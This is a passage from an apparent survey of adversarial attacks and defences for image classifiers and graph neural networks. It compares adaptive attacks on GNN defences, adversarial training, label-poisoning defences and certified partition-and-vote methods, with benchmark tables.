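Chen and colleagues applied GMSA to three defences that update the network. RMC retrains the model for each test image, using the most similar images from a set of altered training images. Like TENT, DENT lowers the entropy of the predictions, but it restarts from the original model each time. DANN, originally a method for adapting to new kinds of data, trains on the labelled training images and the unlabelled test images together.

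The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks for fixed models. For the third column, Chen and colleagues used it to create altered images against a fixed model and then ran the defence on them. The last row shows their own defence, described below.

| Defence | Fixed model, AutoAttack | With defence, AutoAttack | With defence, fixed point attack | With defence, GMSA |
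|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, standard model | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained model | 44.3% | 77.9% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| DENT, adversarially trained model | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| DANN, standard model | 0.0% | 66.6% | 54.0% | 5.5% |
| Retraining with fresh randomness | 45.3% | 72.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% |

All three existing defences lost most or all of their apparent benefit, and two of them did so without GMSA. The fixed point attack was enough against RMC. DENT failed against a basic gradient attack on the original model once Chen and colleagues changed the attack's loss to produce confident wrong predictions. They also report that an attacker who can collect test images and choose their order can break DENT completely.

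GMSA made the clearest difference against DANN. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* reports a similar gap on MNIST for RMC+, a variant of RMC. Its accuracy with a standard model was 80.7% under the fixed point attack but 3.4% under GMSA.

### Why fresh randomness still helped

In Chen and colleagues' own defence, the defender waits for the test batch and then adversarially trains a new model, with new random starting weights and other random choices. The attacker knows the procedure but not these choices, which the defender makes after the attack. In the experiments, the attacker trained ten models in the same way and altered the images to fool them all, but many of the altered images failed to fool the defender's new model. Under the strongest attack, the defence's accuracy was 54.1% on CIFAR-10 and 94.3% on MNIST, compared with 45.3% and 86.6% for a fixed adversarially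 trained model.

The benefit seems to come from secrecy and timing, because the procedure as described does not use the test images in retraining. Gao and colleagues' random-subset proof relies on the same condition, that the attacker cannot predict the learner's random choices. The defence takes a lot of computation because it requires a full run of adversarial training for each batch. An attacker with more than ten practice models might do better. The experiments used clean training data, so they don't show whether fresh randomness helps against poisoned data.

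*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) describes a later defence that combines training on the test batch with the option to reject inputs. The model accepts an input only if it gives the same label to every input within a certain distance of it. The attack used in the tests combines GMSA with a loss that targets misclassified inputs the model will accept. Training on the test batch and rejecting inputs each improved robustness alone, but the combination worked best, outperforming RMC and DANN.

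On CIFAR-10, the combined defence also exceeded the best earlier robust accuracy, 66.56%. That result came from a fixed model that had to classify every input, so the comparison favours the new defence. Attacks designed for fixed models were again much too weak to test the combined defence properly.

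## Defences tested by experiment

Most defences for GNNs assume that attacks follow a certain pattern, for example that false edges connect dissimilar nodes. Such a defence can stop the attacks its designers studied and still fail against an attacker who avoids the pattern. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, tests for this weakness. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 published defences and found that researchers had tested almost none of them this way. They then designed adaptive attacks on edges against seven of the most popular defences.

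### Filtering links between dissimilar nodes

Metattack mostly adds edges between nodes of different classes, and such nodes tend to have different features. GCN-Jaccard uses this pattern to clean the graph before training. For each edge in a citation graph, it computes the Jaccard similarity of the two linked papers, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that occur in either. It deletes edges whose similarity is at or below a threshold, then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

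Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, set the threshold to only 0.01 when they tested this defence. At that setting, the defence deletes a link between two papers that share no vocabulary words, because their similarity is 0. If two papers with 20 vocabulary words each share a single word, their similarity is 1/39, or about 0.026, and the link stays. An attacker can therefore get past the filter by choosing papers from another class that have at least one word in common with the target. Mujkanovic and colleagues restricted Nettack to edges that the filter would keep, and needed about half an hour to produce a first working attack on this defence.

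Before every layer of the network, GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity between the current representations of linked nodes and drops links with a similarity below 0.1. It rescales each node's remaining similarities to add up to 1, then applies an exponential function to turn them into weights. If a node has three neighbours with similarities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, GNNGuard drops the link to the third and rescales the other two similarities to 0.89 and 0.11. The exponential function turns these into weights of 2.43 and 1.12, so before the final smoothing and normalisation, a neighbour that barely passes the filter has almost half the weight of a very similar one.

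The filter also interferes with gradient-based attacks. An edge that the filter drops has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell whether it would be useful. Mujkanovic and colleagues rearranged the calculation during the attack so that every possible edge had a usable gradient, then tested the altered graph on the unmodified defence. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard. This makes sense because the filter only removes edges and can't restore those an attacker has deleted.

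GNNGuard appears to work much better against attacks that don't account for it. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, a single edge change by Nettack before training caused an undefended GCN to misclassify 33.5% of the targets on Cora and 36.4% on CiteSeer. With GNNGuard, the figures were 7.5% and 6.0%. Ngo and colleagues also optimised PR-BCD directly against defended models, which made little difference, but they didn't test attacks designed to bypass a defence's core mechanism. GNNGuard's zero gradients could also hinder a standard gradient attack, so the small difference is weak evidence of robustness.

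### Low-rank approximation and learned graphs

GCN-SVD relies on the observation that Nettack mainly changes the fine detail of the adjacency matrix, which the smaller singular values capture. Before training, the defence replaces the matrix with a low-rank approximation:

A ≈ U_r Σ_r V_rᵀ

This keeps the r largest singular values and sets the others to zero.

Suppose a survey paper has links to nine other papers, while papers t and u have no links. The adjacency matrix has two nonzero singular values, both equal to 3. If an attacker links t to u, the matrix gains two more singular values, both 1, and a rank-2 approximation removes the false link. If the attacker links t to the survey instead, the matrix still has only two nonzero singular values, both now √10, so the approximation keeps the false link at full strength.

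Mujkanovic and colleagues found that adding links to high-degree nodes was particularly effective against GCN-SVD. Differentiating through the defence's low-rank approximation gives unstable gradients, so their attack instead estimates how much of each new edge would survive the approximation. It weights an edge between nodes i and j by (P_ii + P_jj)/2, where P is the projection onto the leading r eigenvectors of the original matrix. In the example, the weight is 1/2 for a link from t to the survey and 0 for a link from t to u, so the attacker would link t to the survey. A first version of the attack took about three days to develop. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges reduced the defence's accuracy to below 24%.

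Pro-GNN learns a cleaner graph while it trains the GCN. It starts with S, a copy of the given adjacency matrix A, and alternates between updating the GCN's weights and updating S. Each update of S has four steps:

1. Take a gradient step that lowers the training loss plus two penalties. One penalty grows as S moves away from A, and the other grows when nodes with different features have strong links.
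2. Reduce every singular value of S by a fixed amount, stopping at zero.
3. Reduce every entry of S by a fixed amount, which removes weak links.
4. Clip the entries to lie between 0 and 1.

Step 2 has a similar effect to GCN-SVD but works gradually. In the survey example with the false link from t to u, suppose each update reduced the singular values by 0.5 and nothing else changed S. After one update, the survey's links would have a weight of 0.83 and the false link a weight of 0.5. After two, the weights would be 0.67 and 0. Under poisoning, however, A already contains the attacker's changes, so the penalty for moving away from A also helps preserve them.

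The first attacks on Pro-GNN seemed to fail, and researchers who stopped there could easily have concluded that it was robust. An altered graph did damage only if the victim trained with the same random seed as the attacker's copy of the model. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by training several copies with different seeds and picking one at random for each step of the attack. They also left the singular-value step out of their copies to save time, and started one attack from an altered graph that had already worked against an ordinary GCN.

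### Robust averaging of neighbours

A GCN combines neighbours' features with a weighted mean, so one extreme neighbour can change the result considerably. Soft-Median-GDC instead gives less weight to neighbours far from the median of the neighbourhood. For a single feature, it multiplies each neighbour's weight by a factor proportional to exp(−c/T), where c is the neighbour's distance from the median and T is a setting called the temperature. As T grows, the result approaches the ordinary weighted mean.

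Suppose four real neighbours have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker adds a neighbour with the value −5. The mean falls from 1.0 to −0.2, but the median is still 1.0. With T at 0.2, the false neighbour's factor is about 10⁻¹³ and the weighted average stays at 1.0. The defence assumes that false neighbours are a minority. If the attacker added five neighbours with the value −5, the median would be −5 and the defence would suppress the real neighbours.

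An attacker needs only a few links to form a majority when a paper has few citations. Soft-Median-GDC partly addresses this by first connecting each node to more distant ones through a random walk that often returns to its starting point. It keeps each node's 64 strongest connections, so the median is taken over more values.

The remaining two of the seven defences use randomness (GRAND) and uncertainty (RGCN). During training, GRAND removes all the features of randomly chosen nodes, averages the remaining features over nearby nodes, and penalises predictions that change depending on which nodes were chosen. RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution and gives less weight to features with high variance.

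### How much robustness remained

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the seven defences on CiteSeer and a version of Cora-ML with 2,485 nodes. They tuned the settings of each defence, and of an undefended GCN, to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy. For comparison, they ran non-adaptive attacks, which they computed on an ordinary GCN and transferred to each defence.

Mujkanovic and colleagues poisoned the graph against the whole test set with Metattack and a new attack called Meta-PGD. Both follow gradients through the victim's training, but Meta-PGD gives each possible change a probability and adjusts all the probabilities together, so it can reverse early choices. At the end, it draws 100 altered graphs from these probabilities and keeps the most damaging one within the budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested attacks on single targets less thoroughly. They computed these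 attacks on fixed models and then retrained the victims on the altered graphs, so a poisoning attack that accounts for training could be stronger.

Robustness was summarised as the area under a curve of accuracy against attack budget. For attacks on the whole test set, only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the graph was counted, because below that level discarding the edges would be the better defence.

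On average, adaptive attacks reduced this measure by 40% compared with non-adaptive ones. The measure is an area, so this doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 40 points. The reduction was statistically significant in 85% of the comparisons and occurred under both poisoning and evasion.

Under attacks on the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers reported. GRAND also did better on CiteSeer than on Cora-ML. These results are upper limits on robustness, because a stronger attack could lower them.

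### Why fixed sets of poisoned graphs overstate a defence

A defence's robustness at a given budget is its accuracy on the worst graph the attacker could produce. A test on a fixed set F of altered graphs measures only the worst result in that set:

min over Ĝ in Φ(G) of accuracy(Ĝ) ≤ min over Ĝ in F of accuracy(Ĝ)

The two sides can differ greatly because researchers usually build F by attacking an undefended GCN. Those graphs contain the edges that do the most damage without a filter, and the defence may have been designed to remove such edges.

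Results for GCN-SVD show how misleading it can be to test a defence with an attack transferred from another model. Lee and Park computed an evasion attack on an ordinary GCN for PubMed, with a budget of 25% of the edges at the test nodes. The attack reduced the GCN's accuracy from 75.1% to 37.1%, but the same changes reduced GCN-SVD's accuracy only from 70.7% to 68.0%. Yet Mujkanovic and colleagues broke GCN-SVD with a 2% budget on Cora-ML. The graphs and data splits differ, but the contrast is large enough that withstanding a transferred attack is not reassuring evidence of robustness.

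Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a preliminary test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust, but one that passes may still be vulnerable. They note that GCN-SVD would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs made to attack it. When they transferred attacks between models, the attack designed for a model damaged it most in 15 of 16 cases.

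### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks while it learns. For changes to edges, the objective is:

minimise over θ: max over G̃ in B(G) of Σ ℓ( f_θ(G̃)_i, y_i )

B(G) is the set of graphs that the attacker could produce from the clean graph G, and the sum covers the labelled nodes. At each step, the defender attacks the current model within the budget and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered graph. The method defends against evasion, since it prepares the model for changes made after training.

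Gosch and colleagues object that earlier tests used the transductive setting, where a model can appear robust by memorising the clean graph. An operator can store a clean copy, as described earlier, but a model can also memorise node labels in its weights. The earlier studies usually combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a first model labels all the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on these pseudo-labels. In these studies, the first model used the clean graph and labelled the test nodes too. The second model can then learn to predict each paper's pseudo-label from its words alone, in which case an attacker who later changes only the citations can't affect its predictions.

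Gosch and colleagues tested adversarial training on GPRGNN, a GNN that learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance. When they trained it on Cora against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contains, its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attacks. They also found that most of the robustness in an earlier study of adversarial training came from self-training. Without self-training, adversarial training could make a GCN less robust.

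They therefore repeated the experiments in the inductive setting, withholding the test nodes from training. The next table shows accuracy under PR-BCD, which they optimised against each trained model. Budgets are relative to the number of edges at the test nodes.

| Graph | Model | No attack | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 82.5% | 57.4% | 38.0% |
| Cora-ML | GPRGNN | 83.5% | 61.9% | 46.6% |
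| Cora-ML | GPRGNN, adversarial training | 82.5% | 73.5% | 69.0% |
| PubMed | GCN | 77.4% | 54.0% | 39.3% |
| PubMed | GPRGNN | 78.8% | 57.0% | 42.7% |
| PubMed | GPRGNN, adversarial training | 80.4% | 73.0% | 68.8% |

The adversarially trained models also used self-training, which may account for part of the gain. Lee and Park separated the two effects on Cora, again in the inductive setting. At a 25% budget, GPRGNN's accuracy was 49.4% with standard training, 51.8% with self-training alone, and 61.1% with both self-training and adversarial training. For a GCN, the figures were 46.9%, 52.7% and 51.7%. Adversarial training helped GPRGNN but added nothing to self-training for the GCN, perhaps because a GCN can't adjust how it combines neighbours.

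The choice of training attacks also matters. When Gosch and colleagues limited only the total number of changes each attack could make, GPRGNN learned to use almost none of the structure of a small social network. When they also limited the changes at each node, the model became more robust and still used the links.

Gosch and colleagues' objection applies to evasion tests but not to poisoning tests, where the model trains on the altered graph and has no clean version to memorize. Adversarial training on edges is still poorly suited to poisoning, because it needs a clean graph to start from. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that a defender with a poisoned graph would train the model to keep its predictions stable around that graph, which might reinforce the attack. They left adversarial training out of their study partly for this reason. The accuracies in the table are therefore weak evidence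 about robustness to poisoned edges.

### Purifying the graph with a separate network

Lee and Park's defence separates repairing the graph from classifying its nodes. The classifier trains normally on the clean graph. A second network, called GPR-GAE, learns to recognise false edges without using any labels:

1. The defender adds random edges to the clean graph, 1.5 times as many as it already has, then deletes 20% of all the edges and gives the rest random weights.
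2. GPR-GAE builds eight representations of each node. One uses only the node's own features, and the others also draw on nodes up to seven links away. The weights for each distance can be negative, so a representation can emphasise nodes two links away while suppressing closer ones.
3. From the representations of two nodes, GPR-GAE estimates the probability that a link between them is real. Training raises this estimate for the original edges and lowers it for the added ones.
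4. At test time, the defender replaces the edge weights with these probabilities, repeats this up to five times, and passes the result to the classifier.

The repetition helps because false edges with lower weights distort the nodes' representations less in the next round. The table shows accuracy on Cora under PR-BCD, which Lee and Park optimised separately against each model. These are evasion attacks in the inductive setting.

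| Model | No attack | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 79.4% | 60.1% | 46.9% | 29.3% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 77.4% | 67.3% | 60.0% | 48.2% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 79.5% | 68.0% | 61.1% | 48.5% |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4% | 75.6% | 69.7% | 61.3% |

Lee and Park tested GPR-GAE against an adaptive attacker who knew the whole system and computed gradients through the purifier, and they tried eight loss functions to find the strongest attack. But they used general-purpose attacks, whereas Mujkanovic and colleagues had to develop special methods to break GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN. Memory limits also made PGD impractical against GPR-GAE even on CiteSeer, and on OGBN-ArXiv they could only transfer attacks from an ordinary GCN. Accuracy on OGBN-ArXiv with a 50% budget was 42.3% with the purifier and 33.1% without it. Lee and Park suggest that the memory needed to attack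 GPR-GAE could count as an advantage for the defender, but it also means that nobody has measured the defence's worst case on a large graph.

The GPR-GAE experiments did not include poisoning attacks, and the method does not carry over to them directly. GPR-GAE learns to treat every edge in its training graph as real. If an attacker had already added false edges to that graph, GPR-GAE would learn to preserve them.

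Ma and colleagues propose a defence that uses language-model features to purify poisoned graphs. They report that it sometimes raised accuracy above the clean-graph level. However, the attackers in their study don't know the victim's model, so these results don't show how the defence would perform against an adaptive attack.

### CoLAT, a defence against false labels

CoLAT, the defence that Bissessur and colleagues propose, applies adversarial training to poisoned labels. It assumes that a false label usually disagrees with the labels of nearby nodes. A classifier and a second GNN, the detector, train in alternation:

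1. Update the classifier on the current labels.
2. Update the detector, which learns to give linked nodes similar vectors if their labels agree and dissimilar vectors if they don't.
3. Score each labelled node by how badly its links fit this pattern, and select the k nodes with the highest scores.
4. Change the label of each selected node to the one that raises the classifier's loss the most, then return to step 1.

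The detector's loss for a link is 1 − s if the labels agree and max(0, s − γ) if they differ, where s is the cosine similarity of the link's two vectors and γ is a margin between 0 and 1. A node's score is the average loss over its links. For example, if γ is 0.5 and a paper's vector has a similarity of 0.9 to each of its four neighbours' vectors, the paper's score is 0.1 when all the labels agree. If an attacker has flipped the paper's label, its score is 0.4 and it is more likely to be selected.

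Step 4 can correct false labels, but it can also introduce new errors. In one run on Cora-ML, where an attacker had flipped 28 labels, CoLAT restored 10 and changed 13 correct labels to wrong ones, which raised the number of wrong labels to 31. Accuracy still improved by 12 points, so removing false labels can't explain the whole gain. The repeated changes may help by preventing the classifier from fitting any suspicious label too closely.

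Bissessur and colleagues' detector improved accuracy more when it was used to change labels repeatedly than when it was used only once. On Cora-ML with 20% of the labels poisoned, a single round of changes raised accuracy by about 1 point under the NTK attack and 8 points under SMulti, while the full method, which repeats the process, raised it by about 13 and 26 points.

The next table compares CoLAT with an undefended GCN at each share of poisoned labels.

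| Graph and attack | Training | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, NTK | Undefended | 82.7% | 76.8% | 64.7% | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| | CoLAT | 83.8% | 83.1% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 53.4% |
| Cora-ML, SMulti | Undefended | 82.7% | 75.9% | 66.7% | 49.3% | 35.6% |
| | CoLAT | 83.8% | 82.3% | 78.8% | 74.7% | 67.4% |
| CiteSeer, NTK | Undefended | 74.1% | 74.0% | 67.2% | 36.8% | 33.2% |
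| | CoLAT | 74.2% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| CiteSeer, SMulti | Undefended | 74.1% | 68.4% | 67.4% | 61.7% | 41.0% |
| | CoLAT | 74.2% | 71.0% | 71.4% | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| PubMed, NTK | Undefended | 79.4% | 73.5% | 69.4% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| | CoLAT | 81.7% | 77.0% | 77.1% | 74.5% | 76.4% |
| PubMed, SMulti | Undefended | 79.4% | 74.8% | 74.3% | 60.2% | 49.9% |
| | CoLAT | 81.7% | 79.0% | 78.4% | 74.9% | 71.1% |

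CoLAT was more accurate than the undefended GCN in every column, by anywhere from less than one point to about 41 points. Some of this variation is noise. Under NTK on PubMed, for example, CoLAT did better with 30% of the labels poisoned than with 20%, and its results at 20% had a standard deviation of 5.5 points. PIGNN, a method designed for random label errors, beat CoLAT in three of the 24 poisoned settings.

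These tests did not include an adaptive attack on CoLAT. The flips in NTK and SMulti are chosen by approximating an ordinary GNN, without taking the detector into account. An attacker who knew about CoLAT could flip the labels of several linked papers to the same wrong class, so that their links looked consistent, or choose papers whose neighbours already had mixed labels. Either approach might do less damage to an undefended model but more to one defended by CoLAT.

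### Costs in accuracy, computation and generality

Some defences lower accuracy even when there is no attack. In Lee and Park's tests on CiteSeer, an ordinary GCN reached 71.5% accuracy on the clean graph, compared with 69.8% for GCN-Jaccard and 66.7% for GCN-SVD. With GPR-GAE, accuracy was 71.2%. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that defences with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust, so robustness doesn't seem to require this loss.

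Memory and computing time are larger obstacles for several methods. GCN-SVD turns a sparse matrix into one where nearly every entry can be nonzero. For PubMed, that means storing about 389 million numbers in place of 44,324 edges. In Lee and Park's experiments, GCN-SVD ran out of memory on OGBN-ArXiv with 80 gigabytes per graphics card. Pro-GNN recomputes the singular values repeatedly during training. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated that reproducing their experiments with Pro-GNN and GRAND would take several days on a graphics card.

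Adversarial training runs an attack at nearly every training step, and in Lee and Park's version each attack takes 20 steps. GPR-GAE and CoLAT scale better because their computing requirements grow with the number of edges rather than the number of possible node pairs. CoLAT still has to train two networks, a classifier and a detector, but on OGBN-ArXiv Bissessur and colleagues kept much of the benefit even when they updated the detector only once every 20 classifier steps.

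CoLAT can run on the large OGBN-ArXiv graph, but it was not effective against every attack there. When the NTK attack flipped 30% of the labels, CoLAT raised accuracy from 47.4% to 61.8%, though it made almost no difference at 5% and 10%. Against the SMulti attack at 30%, it raised accuracy only from 20.7% to 24.9%.

Many of these defences also depend on homophily. GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard and Pro-GNN treat links between dissimilar nodes as suspicious, and CoLAT does the same for links between nodes with different labels. In the version of Chameleon that Lee and Park used, only 23% of edges connect nodes of the same class, so many real links would look suspicious. Bissessur and colleagues tested CoLAT on Actor, another heterophilous graph. Without an attack, CoLAT lowered accuracy from 29.4% to 27.8%. It was also slightly worse than no defence when NTK had flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels.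 Under SMulti, however, it raised accuracy from 20.0% to 24.4% when 10% of the labels were flipped.

Adversarial training depends less on homophily because the model can learn how to use each node's neighbours. On the Squirrel dataset, with a 25% evasion budget, Gosch and colleagues' adversarially trained GPRGNN reached 28.9% accuracy, compared with 15.3% for the same model with standard training and 6.9% for a GCN. Its clean accuracy was 38.4%, 3.5 points below the GCN's.

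## Proven limits on what an attacker can change

A certificate rules out every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet devised, whereas an experiment tests only particular attacks. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test samples that are both correctly classified and certified at a given budget. At a budget of zero, it equals ordinary accuracy.

Most of the certificates covered here come from a vote among many models trained on different data. The others come from writing the training of a single network as a set of equations.

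### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, applied the idea behind Gao and colleagues' voting proof to neural networks. Their method, DPA, works as follows:

1. Compute a hash of each training sample and use it to assign the sample to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. For each test sample, output the class that gets the most votes from the models. If two classes tie, output the one with the lower number.

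The hash must depend only on the sample itself, so that adding or removing one sample never moves another to a different part. Training on the same data must also always give the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples and fix the random seeds. A model's vote can then change only if the attacker has changed the part it was trained on.

The guarantee follows by counting. Adding or removing one sample affects one part, so r such changes alter at most r votes. The worst that can happen to a vote is that it moves from the winning class c to a rival c′, which narrows the gap between them by two. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

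r ≤ ⌊(n_c − n_c′ − t) / 2⌋ for every rival c′

where n_c and n_c′ are the vote counts, t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 80 models vote, with 50 for the winner, 20 for the runner-up and 10 for other classes. The gap is 30, so 15 changes can at worst produce a tie at 35 votes each. If the winner has the lower class number, it wins the tie and the prediction tolerates 15 changes. Otherwise, the prediction tolerates 14 changes, which leave the winner ahead by at least 36 to 34.

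Altering a sample counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one that may land in another part. No prediction can tolerate more than k/2 changes, since the gap is never larger than k. More parts therefore allow larger guarantees but leave less data for each model.

The next table shows this trade-off for images. The last column gives the number of changes that DPA can certify for at least half of the test images. In the rows marked "labels", Levine and Feizi used SS-DPA, a variant that assumes the attacker can only flip labels. Each model trains on all the images but uses only the labels from its own part.

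| Dataset | Attacker changes | Parts | Accuracy of single models | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | whole samples | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | whole samples | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | whole samples | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | labels | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | labels | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

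On MNIST, each of the 3,000 models was trained on about 20 images and was wrong half the time, but their combined vote was still accurate. CIFAR-10 is harder, and splitting the training data into 250 parts instead of 50 made the guarantee smaller because the individual models became too inaccurate. Sharing the unlabelled images among all the models solved this problem for attacks on labels.

The most extreme result comes from distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, the task on which Liu and colleagues had attacked label propagation. A specialised version of SS-DPA reached 95.5% accuracy, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. A vote needs at least 11,904 parts to tolerate that many flips, so each model had about one label and nearly all the information came from the unlabelled images.

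Sharing those images is safe only if the attacker can't alter or add to them. In a transductive system where anyone can submit unlabelled samples, a single fake image would be in every model's training data and could change every vote. So the method with the largest guarantees against false labels gives no guarantee against the attacks that Carlini studied.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the basic scheme by using each sample in several models, which gives larger guarantees. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, partition and vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided that the models use the most data-efficient learner available. Changing the vote itself may therefore gain little more, which leaves the learner as the main thing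 to improve, especially on graphs, where learners still need a lot of work.

### Why splitting a graph fails

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that plain partitioning works badly on the usual benchmark graphs because they have too few labels and edges to divide up.

Cora-ML has 1,124 labels when 40% of its nodes are labeled. Splitting them into 281 parts and training a model on each would certify predictions against at most 140 label flips. But each model would get four labels on average for a task with seven classes, so most models couldn't learn about every class. Even with 80 parts, a vote among GCNs was only about 40% accurate, compared with 78.77% for one GCN trained on all the labels.

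Splitting the edges causes a different problem, because each part gets too few of them. With 50 parts, each has about 160 of Cora-ML's edges, and the average node has 0.11 neighbours. A GCN trained on such a graph has almost no neighbours to average, so it has to classify each paper by its own words. Gosch and colleagues found that beyond about 30 parts, the vote was less accurate than a plain neural network that ignores the edges.

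### Filling in each part

Gosch and colleagues' solution, ST-GPA, fills each part with artificial data before training its final model. Against label flips, the method has these steps:

1. Assign each known label to a part using a hash of its node's features. Every part keeps the whole graph and all the features.
2. Within each part, run a version of label propagation from the part's few labels. Add the 50 highest-scoring nodes of each class as pseudo-labels.
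3. Train a GNN on the real labels and pseudo-labels, and add its 50 most confident predictions for each class.
4. Train a final GNN on all of these labels and give it one vote.

Label propagation comes first because it can work with ten labels, which give a GNN little to learn from. In each round of the version in step 2, a node's new score is 90% the weighted sum of its neighbours' scores and 10% its own starting label, if it has one, so the known labels are not held fixed.

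To protect against edge changes, the defender instead splits the edges and gives every part all the labels and features. A GNN trained on a part's few edges predicts a class for every node. The defender then links the pairs of nodes that this GNN most confidently puts in the same class and trains a second GNN on the resulting graph. In most experiments, the defender added as many as 20 times the number of edges in the original graph. To protect against both kinds of change, the defender splits both the labels and the edges and generates both kinds of artificial data.

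The proof holds even with artificial data, because each part's artificial data depend only on that part's share of the labels or edges and on data the attacker can't change. On Cora-ML, a false label in part 7 might corrupt all 350 pseudo-labels from a round of label propagation, but they would all be in part 7, which has only one vote. If the defender had instead computed the pseudo-labels once from all the known labels and copied them to every part, the same false label could have changed all 80 votes.

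### How much ST-GPA can certify

In a test with three kinds of GNN and no attack, ST-GPA raised accuracy to about 80% when it split the labels, 76% when it split the edges, and 67% when it split both. Certified accuracy starts from these values and falls as the attacker's budget grows. It must reach zero once the budget exceeds half the number of parts, which is 40 label flips with 80 parts or 400 edge changes with 800 parts.

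Gosch and colleagues also tested label flips on a small version of Cora-ML with two classes. ST-GPA's certified accuracy was 66.5% when the attacker could flip 5% of the labels and 36.2% at 10%. An exact method, described below, certified 68.7% and 32.6%. Being this close is a good result for ST-GPA, since the task has few labels to split. However, its result at 5% had a standard deviation of 17.8 points.

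The combined certificate is much weaker on small graphs, because splitting both labels and edges leaves so little data in each part that the defender can use only about ten parts. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that using so few parts gives hardly any certified accuracy against even one false label or edge. The defender can split PubMed, a larger graph, into 200 parts.

Training time limits the edge certificate on large graphs. On PubMed, training on one part took 9.3 seconds on an older graphics card when the method added as many edges as the graph already had, so 800 parts would take about two hours. On OGBN-ArXiv, one part took 67.8 seconds, or about 15 hours for 800, and useful results usually require adding many more edges than that. The label certificate needs fewer parts and no artificial edges, and it scaled to OGBN-ArXiv.

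ST-GPA also depends on homophily, because both label propagation and the artificial edges rely on linked nodes sharing a class. On synthetic graphs, the method began to help when about 60% of edges connected nodes of the same class, and it worked well when that share exceeded 70%. The share is 81% in the Cora graph but far below 60% in heterophilous graphs such as Chameleon.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so the ensemble's vote may withstand larger attacks than the proof covers. To test this, Gosch and colleagues used Meta-PGD to compute an attack on an ordinary GCN, then trained the ensemble on the altered graph. Accuracy hardly fell. This result may overstate the ensemble's robustness, because GCN-SVD also looked robust against attacks computed on another model, and nobody has yet designed an adaptive attack on this kind of ensemble.

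### The network that ignores edges

Edge attacks can't change the predictions of a network that uses only each node's own features, so its certified accuracy against them equals its ordinary accuracy at every budget. An edge certificate is therefore useful only where its certified accuracy is higher than the ordinary accuracy of such a network. Mujkanovic and colleagues also used this baseline when they tested defences.

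The table shows the accuracy in Gosch and colleagues' experiments when there is no attack. APPNP is a GNN that classifies each node from its own features and then spreads the predictions along the edges.

| Graph | Network without edges | GCN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.02% | 78.77% | 85.13% |
| CiteSeer | 70.35% | 67.46% | 72.30% |
| Cora | 67.78% | 76.18% | 83.39% |
| PubMed | 73.09% | 83.66% | 87.49% |

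The ST-GPA edge ensemble has an accuracy of about 76% before any attack, only a few points above this baseline, so it falls below the baseline after losing only a few certificates.

It is also unclear how much of that small lead comes from the graph. When Cora-ML's edges are split into 800 parts, each model gets about ten real citations among 2,810 papers. The artificial edges come from predictions based almost entirely on words and labels, so the gain over the baseline may come from self-training. A stronger baseline would run the same procedure with no citations. It would be immune to edge attacks at any budget, and it might be just as accurate.

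The baseline applies only to some attacks. A network without edges is also immune to fake unlabelled nodes if it trains only on the labelled ones, but false labels and altered features of labelled nodes can still affect it.

### Certificates against injected nodes

A fake node can have many links, so a certificate that counts edges gives little protection against it. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two versions of PGNNCert, which also splits the graph and takes a vote.

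The edge-centred version assigns each edge to one part, so a fake node with 20 edges can affect 20 parts. The node-centred version treats each edge as two one-way messages and puts all the messages a node sends into the same part. The messages a fake node sends therefore all fall in one part, however many real nodes receive them. The messages it receives may fall in other parts, but they change only its own output, which doesn't affect training because the node has no label. Changing one ordinary edge affects up to two parts, since its two nodes may send their messages in different parts.

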